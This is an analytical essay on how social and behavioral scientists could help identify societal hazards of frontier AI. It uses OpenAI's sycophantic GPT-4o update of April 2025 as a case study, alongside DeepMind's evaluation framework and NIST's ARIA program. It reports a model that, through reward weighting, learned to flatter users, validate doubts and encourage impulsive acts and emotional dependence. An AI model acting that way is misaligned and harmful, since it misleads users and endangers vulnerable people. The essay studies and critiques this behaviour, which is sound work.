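# Social and behavioral science in finding the hazards of frontier AI

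## Background: societal hazards and the people who look for them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to write, program, look things up and talk through their problems. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests it against a list of dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Engineers and machine-learning researchers write most of these lists. Some dangers, however, depend on people and institutions at least as much as on software. A chatbot might talk its users into false beliefs, or become a lonely person's only company. Social and behavioral scientists were studying influence and dependence long before chatbots existed. It is still unclear how much their involvement changes what a developer finds before release.

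### Hazards and hazard lists

The vocabulary of hazards comes from older industries where accidents kill people. A *hazard* is a property or use of a system that could lead to harm. A live wire behind a wall panel is a hazard even if nobody ever touches it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards and divides risk management into five steps. A company plans by setting the scope and deciding how much risk it will accept, identifies risks, analyzes how likely and how severe they are, evaluates whether they are acceptable, and mitigates those that are not. *Hazard identification* is the part where people list what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad it is.

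Every later step works from the list of hazards, so missing a hazard is usually worse than misjudging one. If a team lists a hazard but puts its probability at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand, somebody still has to test for it, an outsider can dispute the number, and a near miss will prompt a second look. A hazard that never reached the list has no test and nobody responsible for it. The Institute of Quarrying Australia's training course *Hazard and Risk Identification Principles* warns that the resulting risks may "not be controlled at all". A safeguard against a listed hazard sometimes blocks an unlisted one too, but nobody would know to check whether it does.

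Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint domain for automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The company writes scenarios and capability levels for each domain and bases its tests on those scenarios. If a model reaches none of the listed levels, the company deems the risk acceptable and can deploy the model. That judgment depends on how complete the list is, because these tests would miss a severe hazard outside the four domains. The company says it keeps looking for further domains, and other Google policies cover less severe risks.

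A *completeness claim* is the claim that a hazard list leaves out nothing important. Australian law requires one from offshore oil and gas operators, who must identify all hazards that could cause a major accident. The regulator's guidance, NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), warns that an earlier study that found no hazards may have been a poor study, and that a recorded incident is only one example out of a vast range of possible ones. It says checklists are fine as a final check but do not encourage lateral thinking. Much of NOPSEMA's remedy is to involve the right people. Few individuals have expertise on all hazards, so operators should assemble the right mix of expertise and include the workers who will be exposed.

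Unlike an oil platform, a general-purpose chatbot has no engineering drawings or physical boundary, and its makers cannot list everything people will do with it. Ziosi and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that ready-made taxonomies of AI risk can seem more complete than they are. They also point out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on voluntary reports and may overrepresent incidents that caught the public's attention.

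### What the developers' lists contain

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to submit one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve developers that had a framework in December 2025. Eleven listed biological or chemical weapons, and eleven listed some form of cyberattack. Eight listed loss of control over AI systems or a closely related risk, such as AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, and none of the twelve listed emotional dependence. OpenAI had dropped persuasiveness as a risk category earlier in 2025,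 according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

The documents show little sign that the short list of risks came from a long search. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the companies monitored only two to four risk domains, and most did not explain why they had left others out. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on processes for finding new domains. The grades cover published commitments, so a company may well do more internally. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that when developers do describe how they find hazards, they mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, with no systematic method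 behind them. A workshop can find only the hazards its participants think of, so if developers rely on workshops, it matters a great deal who takes part.

The frameworks' lists of hazards emphasize subjects like virology and hacking partly because testers can learn a lot about a model's grasp of them by giving it problems to solve. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frameworks concentrate on such capabilities and pay less systematic attention to the context of deployment, and that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal. The frameworks also grew out of AI safety research and its concern with catastrophe, while harms to ordinary users fell largely to a separate research community, AI ethics.

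### Hazards that need a person to complete them

A *sociotechnical hazard* arises from a model together with its users and institutions, so examining the model alone won't reveal it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses misinformation to illustrate the idea. Testing a model can show how often it gets facts wrong, but whether anyone is deceived depends on who is using it, in what setting, and whether the application marks its content as synthetic.

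Even an accurate answer can be dangerous, depending on who receives it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers put suicide-related questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three refused the high-risk "how-to" questions and answered the very low-risk factual ones, but they diverged on questions in between, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the US. A correct answer to that question would be useful to someone taking up hunting in Montana and of little practical use to a reader in a country that bans private gun ownership. It could be lethal for an American who has spent the evening telling the chatbot that life is not worth living, but a tester who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these people received it.

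Persuasion and manipulation are two of these hazards, and people use both words loosely. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define *persuasion* as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behavior, and *manipulation* as persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A doctor who shows a smoker the mortality figures is only persuading, while a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating. Real cases are harder to classify, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. This makes it hard to write a test for manipulation.

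Persuasion can be a hazard even if that argument is never settled. In an experiment with 8,221 participants that Bengio and colleagues list, AI-written political propaganda had an effect of 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for propaganda from real covert campaigns. In another experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of AI suggestions that favored one side, and their beliefs moved by 13 points. This experiment is more telling about manipulation, because it is hard to reason about an unnoticed influence, and fewer than 30 percent of the participants noticed the bias.

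Emotional dependence is a different kind of hazard because it can arise without anyone intending it. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have attracted tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues report that some users have become strongly dependent or delusional. They also report that some people have taken their own lives after extended conversations with chatbots, though investigations into those incidents were continuing when they wrote. But chatbots built for mental health support produce small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, so a rule against emotional conversation would also remove this benefit.

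Some harms may appear only across millions of users. Suppose a model gives slightly slanted answers about vaccines, and one user in a thousand decides against vaccinating a child as a result. An experiment with 1,500 participants would include one or two such people, far too few to distinguish from chance. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and the same rate among them would mean at least 700,000 such decisions. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason to measure even low-level effects on individuals. It is much less certain whether small effects do add up in this way. Bengio and colleagues call the wider societal consequences of eroded personal autonomy highly speculative and say methods for detecting such aggregate effects are lacking.

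### What each discipline brings

Social scientists can contribute both knowledge and methods to a hazard list, and the methods are useful for quite different things.

Psychologists and political scientists rely heavily on the randomized experiment. They randomly assign some participants to talk to a model and others not to, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100, then had some of them discuss the topic with a model while a control group read one-sided information cards. Because both groups saw slanted material, a larger shift among those who talked to the model would point to the conversation as the cause. Experiments are the best tool here for showing cause, but persuasion is easier in the laboratory. Outside it, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a message has to reach people, who may also hear competing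 views. They found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective in the real world.

Social scientists use surveys to measure how common a problem is, which experiments cannot do. Much of the skill is in choosing the sample. If every member of a population has a known chance of selection, about a thousand answers can describe the whole population to within roughly three percentage points. Ten thousand complaints sent to a company cannot do this, because the people who complain are not typical users. Much of the evidence about AI harms is closer to a collection of complaints than to a survey. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence on fake AI-generated content came from incident databases, with few population-level studies. Surveys can also miss problems that people may be too embarrassed to report, and dependence on a chatbot could easily be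 one of them.

Both methods also require the researcher to know in advance what to ask about. Fieldwork and interviews, which sociologists and anthropologists use, require this much less. The researcher watches people use a system at home or at work and asks open questions, and may find a hazard that nobody had listed. Weidinger and colleagues make a related point when they recommend studying how people actually try to use a system, rather than how its designers intended. Similarly, NOPSEMA wants platform workers involved because their own experience gives them ideas about what could go wrong. Thirty interviews provide almost no information about how often a hazard occurs. This may matter less than engineers tend to assume for hazard identification in the strict sense, which comes before estimating frequency.

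Economists study incentives and what happens when many people act at once. Bengio and colleagues give the standard argument that a company has less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It presumably has less reason to look for them as well. Even a careful researcher can miss aggregate effects by experimenting only on individual cases. One study in the same report estimated that AI-written consumer complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. The first customers to use AI would benefit, but if every customer did, companies may tighten their rules, and those who write their own letters could end up worse off than before.

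Psychiatrists work with one person at a time. Clinical judgment means interpreting a statement in light of the person's history and present state, for example to tell whether a remark about being watched is a joke or the start of a delusion, or whether a question about guns comes from a hunter. Answering the firearm question takes this skill, and a list of forbidden topics is a poor substitute for it. However, clinicians see only the people who reach them, and a patient who became delusional while using a chatbot might have become delusional anyway.

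When a developer catches or misses a societal hazard before release, there are two questions to ask: what exactly did it find or miss, and did expertise, method or authority make the difference? Any one of these can be present without the others. Engineers can run a randomized experiment without a psychologist, and a psychologist who only attends a meeting brings expertise but no data. Either may see the hazard clearly and have no authority to delay the launch.

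## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users, April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a GPT-4o update so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published afterwards, describes the company's review process in enough detail for outsiders to trace how the update passed each check that might have caught the problem.

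OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

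Some of the flattery was silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company linked this behavior to risks to mental health and a risk of emotional over-reliance.

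### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains a chat model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and each has a weight.

The weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on user approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody told it to.

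The April 2025 update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

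### What each check could see

Before release, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts without involving users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, even on the tests of behavior. Such evaluations can compare a new model with an old one very precisely, but only on the questions somebody thought to include. None of the evaluations used for deployment tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, discouraged it.

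Staff also talked to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These were much better suited to finding a problem that nobody had listed, because a person in conversation can notice things they weren't told to look for. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who had internalized the Model Spec, and says the work involves judgment and taste. It does not describe them as psychologists or other social scientists. Some testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

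OpenAI could block a launch over the results of its safety evaluations, but these focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. It also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. For frontier models, it checked for help with cyberattacks and bioweapons and used red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave badly to find its faults. These tests could easily miss flattery, because a flattered user has no malicious intent and each flattering answer may look harmless by itself. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework that month.

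In the last step, an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. This resembles a psychologist's experiment, and it did show which version people preferred. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, were also more likely to come back daily. But people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well on such a test. Thumbs-up data had also helped to train the model, so the test partly measured whether the training had worked.

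OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers felt that something was wrong with it. The company released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

### Expertise, measurement or authority

People without training in psychology noticed the problem, which weakens the case that OpenAI needed psychologists to catch it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite warning than OpenAI does. They write that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, because the team may have identified sycophancy in the channel before launch but recorded something vaguer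 in the formal review.

Others at OpenAI also had relevant knowledge. In 2020 its safety and policy researchers worried about Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By 2025 OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied users' emotional attachment, but OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process.

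A psychologist might still have changed how colleagues understood the warning. A warning that a model may encourage someone in a manic episode is probably harder to overrule than a complaint that it is too eager to please, because it sounds like a safety problem rather than a matter of taste. This is the best argument that OpenAI lacked the right expertise, but it can't be tested on this one launch. The argument that OpenAI knew too little about its users is somewhat stronger. The company wrote afterward that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Surveys and interviews are the ordinary ways to learn how people use a product.

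The evidence that measurement was missing is more direct, since no release test tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had developed such a test in 2022, and that OpenAI's own was still in progress. A crude version might have a model judge a set of poems twice, once for a user who claims to have written them and once for a user who claims to dislike them, and count how often the verdict changes. But a bad score might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI used its existing evaluations for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

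The remaining explanation, authority, best accounts for the final decision. The company knew its testers had doubts but gave more weight to the user metrics. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, called this the biggest miss. But OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Ignoring them was reckless if they rarely object, but if they object to half of all updates, a company that always listened to them would lose many real improvements.

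From the record, I think the problems of measurement and authority were connected, because without a sycophancy score the testers had only an impression to weigh against several favorable numbers. Incentives made this worse. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for the product team, and the flattering version raised it.

The rollback did not remove the hazard either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was one of them. If testers mostly compare each version with the one before, they may notice a sudden jump like the one in HH and miss a slow drift over several updates.

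### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems of model behavior, including deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. This fairly directly addresses the limited authority of such evidence in launch decisions. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. None of the promised changes included bringing in psychologists or other social scientists.

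Meanwhile, reports of more serious harm were accumulating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital care. OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Much of the early information came from outside the company. In March, for example, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

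By October OpenAI was working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the clinicians wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, rated the safety of the models' answers and advised OpenAI on its approach. They therefore worked mainly on defining and measuring a hazard that users and journalists had already reported.

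### How many users are in distress

The same document gave estimates of how common these conversations are. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one of these groups.

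Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cites Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users at the time. At a rate of 0.07%, 560,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The true number could be quite different, because OpenAI tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose 0.05 percent of users, or 400,000 people, really show such signs, and the detector catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly, for the same total of 560,000, and would miss 80,000 people who show the signs. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

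None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since some of the people counted would have been psychotic or suicidal anyway, and some may have opened ChatGPT because they were already in distress.

### What counts as a good answer

When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a response was desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two clinicians who each approved half of the answers at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the most agreement possible beyond chance. If chance agreement is 50 percent, 71 percent becomes (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42 and 77 percent becomes 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians therefore share a good deal of judgment, but a developer still has to choose between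 them on many hard cases.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests.) Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on emotional reliance and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on mental health. The August version launched more than three months after the sycophancy episode, before either test existed.

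The early scores were low partly by design, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models were getting wrong. The later scores also need some caution. An AI model does the grading, and OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models and to track their performance, so a high score mostly means that the model follows OpenAI's guides. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the answers improved. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is a large improvement but less dramatic than the automated scores suggest. (The automated comparison was with an earlier GPT-5, so the two sets of figures do not line up exactly.)

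### Advisers and lawsuits

In October 2025 OpenAI also set up a council of outside researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council advises, asks questions and helps define healthy interactions with AI, while the company remains responsible for decisions. Before the council formally existed, some of its members had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents.

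In January 2026, OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would get around the protections. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the mode was still coming. It is unclear how much the council's opposition contributed to the delay, because the company's age detection system was also misclassifying about 12 percent of minors as adults. The members had the expertise to identify a hazard and did so, but they could not veto the launch.

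OpenAI has since brought some of this work closer to its product teams. Its *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) mentions the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy and more than 260 mental health experts who work with OpenAI.

Courts are now examining what OpenAI knew. The company faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025, and in early 2026 a California court coordinated a number of mental health cases into a single proceeding, as OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion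 as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

These are still allegations. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in one case over a teenager's death and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. The April update also cannot account for all the alleged harm. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued after his suicide, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, weeks before the update was released. OpenAI's own account of April describes a training mistake, which is some evidence against a plan to manipulate anyone. It also shows that the company gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts.

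### The tests of 2026

OpenAI's tests have become considerably more realistic since then. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests using long conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each conversation develops in response to what the model writes, and all of the model's messages are graded, whereas the standard tests grade only the final answer. The longer tests could therefore catch a model that starts sensibly but gradually gives in to a delusional user, even if it passed the standard tests. In cases that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, gave acceptable messages 99.1 percent of the time on mental health, 95.3 percent on emotional reliance and 85.6 percent on self-harm.

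The company also took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted violations. From the results, it forecast that bad mental health responses would fall from about 0.03 to 0.02 percent. The method uses what real people wrote, so it depends less on a tester's imagination. But replacing a single reply cannot show how a person changes over weeks of talking to a model. The card also has no separate section on sycophancy, and the three simulated-user tests are about people in distress. Those tests would probably not catch a model that tells a contented user that a bad business plan is brilliant.

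In August 2026 OpenAI faced a choice similar to the one in April 2025. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its card for that month's updates, reports that the share of acceptable messages in the simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7 percent with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was statistically significant, and the rate of unacceptable messages tripled. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

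This decision was better informed than the earlier one because the warning was quantified, the live experiment measured bad responses as well as popularity, and OpenAI published the conflicting results. Still, "no increase" is weak evidence when the relevant conversations are so rare. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, a trial with 100,000 users would include only about 150 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the card does not give the trial's size. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its next model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of the simulated-user tests.

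## Google DeepMind's three-layer framework for safety evaluation

OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update mostly examined the model's answers. About eighteen months earlier, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued that tests of this kind cannot establish whether a system is safe. They proposed also testing how the system affects the people who use it and the society around them. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) names this framework as one of two prominent examples of the move toward broader evaluation.

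The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a machine by working out how each component could fail and adding up the results. This works badly when people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen without any component failing. Suppose a chatbot correctly states a medicine's dose per kilogram, and a parent multiplies it by the child's weight in pounds. The child gets more than twice the right dose, and a test of the chatbot's medical knowledge would not reveal the problem.

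Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers according to what they test.

| | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model and its parts, such as training data and filters | People using the system in a particular application | Institutions, the economy, the natural environment |
| Methods | Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), human ratings, red teaming | Behavioral experiments, user research, monitoring of use | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |
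| Disciplines | Machine learning, with subject experts as raters | Psychology, human-computer interaction, behavioral economics | Economics, sociology, anthropology, political science |
| Best placed to do it | The model's developer | The company that builds the application | Governments and other outside bodies |
| When | From the choice of training data onward | Before release with volunteers, and afterward | Forecasts and pilots before wide release, direct measurement after it |

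Evaluation at the three layers doesn't have to happen in order. Psychologists can study how people come to trust a machine before anyone has trained the model, and economists can study what an older technology did to jobs. Early evaluation has more influence on the product, while later evaluation has better information, so the framework calls for evaluation at several points. The division of labor is also looser than the table suggests. OpenAI both develops its models and runs ChatGPT, so under this scheme it is responsible for human interaction as well as capability.

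### Misinformation at each layer

At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model states falsehoods. They can check its claims against Wikipedia, or use TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model repeats false answers it learned from human writing. A developer can run such tests throughout training at little cost. But an error rate doesn't measure how believable the content is. Almost nobody will believe a fake video of a scuba-diving cat, but a genuine photograph presented as proof of a false claim may mislead many people.

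At the human interaction layer, researchers show people a model's output and measure what they believe afterward. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Experiments can also show that a safeguard creates a hazard. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that labeling some content as false can make unlabeled content seem more accurate, so a company that labels half of all fake images might make the other half more convincing. Testing the model alone could not reveal this effect, because it depends on what readers infer from a missing label. Researchers still need to confirm the effect for generative AI. Google DeepMind's later experiments on harmful manipulation also belong to this layer.

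Fakes may harm even people who never see one. Once anyone can fake a recording, an official caught on video taking a bribe can dismiss the genuine footage as synthetic. An experiment on whether people believe fakes would miss this harm, which comes from people no longer believing something real. At the systemic layer, researchers would instead measure trust in the news across a whole population, or how much of what people read is false. Allen and colleagues (2020) measured the latter for ordinary fake news, using nationally representative samples of what Americans consumed on phones, computers and television, and the same method could be extended to synthetic content. Researchers could also use AI companies' own usage data, which Anthropic has searched for societal harms.

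### The survey of 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 10, 2023. They sorted the evaluations using a *harm taxonomy*, an organized list of the ways a technology can hurt people. They built it by merging earlier taxonomies into six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety (leaks of private or dangerous information), malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

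Most of the evaluations were at the capability layer, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters targeted text, only four dealt with audio, and the team found none for video. Especially few covered information and safety harms, socioeconomic and environmental harms, or harms to human autonomy, which include manipulation and dependence.

Many tests could still leave most of an area uncovered. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyped pictures of a social group. Sixty covered only text, and about 14 dealt with bias about gender and occupation, while none covered age, religion, disability or social class. Some tests were also badly made. Blodgett and colleagues found that one measure of harmful stereotyping counted innocuous word pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Psychologists and political scientists routinely check that a test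 measures what it is meant to measure, and this is useful even for tests without human participants.

Convenience explains part of this pattern. The GPT-3 paper used a modified version of a 2019 test of sentiment bias, the paper on Google DeepMind's Gopher model used a version with more prompts, and Google later drew on the Gopher prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity. Developers on tight schedules reuse the tests they have, so they are less likely to test for a hazard that has no existing test, however serious it is.

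The survey probably missed some work, as its authors acknowledge. They relied on what they and their reviewers already knew, and they left out tests that nobody had yet applied to generative AI. They could easily have overlooked a psychologist's study in an unfamiliar journal, so the shortage of human studies may have been somewhat less severe than it looked.

### Whether the gaps have closed

Half a year later, Google DeepMind's *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) still described significant gaps in evaluation. Many evaluations covered only text, and the company wanted more tests in languages other than English and more attention to cultural context.

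*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that reported social impact evaluations after a model's release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of them, or 85 percent. Developers produced 17 about their own models and another 20 comparing their own models with other companies'. Many people are evidently willing to do this work, but most of these post-release evaluations came from people who had no power over the launch.

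No later survey appears to have repeated the 2023 count layer by layer, so evidence on the layers is piecemeal. OpenAI's simulated conversations of 2026 are closer to human interaction than a single prompt is, but they still involve no humans. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues considered the use of simulated participants too immature to rely on for decisions about AI development. There is less to report on the systemic layer, where Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that methods for assessing some aggregate effects were still lacking.

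### NIST's ARIA program

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closer than most to putting the framework into practice. Its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) began with a pilot in 2024. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) cites Weidinger and colleagues for the claim that existing tests neglect systemic impacts and how people act on what AI tells them. According to Technical.ly, about 20 people, including social and cognitive scientists, were to contribute, but nobody worked on the project full-time.

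ARIA tests each application at three levels. In *model testing*, testers give it a fixed script of prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then fill in a questionnaire. Model testing and red teaming mostly concern capability, field testing concerns human interaction, and nothing in the pilot measured systemic impact, so these levels do not match the three layers. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions effects on the workforce only as a possible later expansion, if resources allow.

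NIST used harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. One type of application had to discuss a television series without revealing what happens after a given episode, which stood in for withholding information such as details about dangerous biological materials. A meal planner that had to respect allergies and diets stood in for systems that serve some groups worse than others, and a travel planner stood in for systems that confidently state falsehoods. These substitutes make the tests safe and reusable. It is unclear how well the results transfer, since a model that withholds television spoilers may not withhold information about a pathogen.

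Five organizations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). For the red teaming, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online event open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). One reason for opening the event to the public was the criticism that in-house red teams are not diverse enough and favor the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might choose. The organizers wanted a multidisciplinary group and invited AI researchers, security professionals, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers, among others. Psychologists and sociologists could enroll, but Kennedy and colleagues do not name them among the invited groups.

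NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

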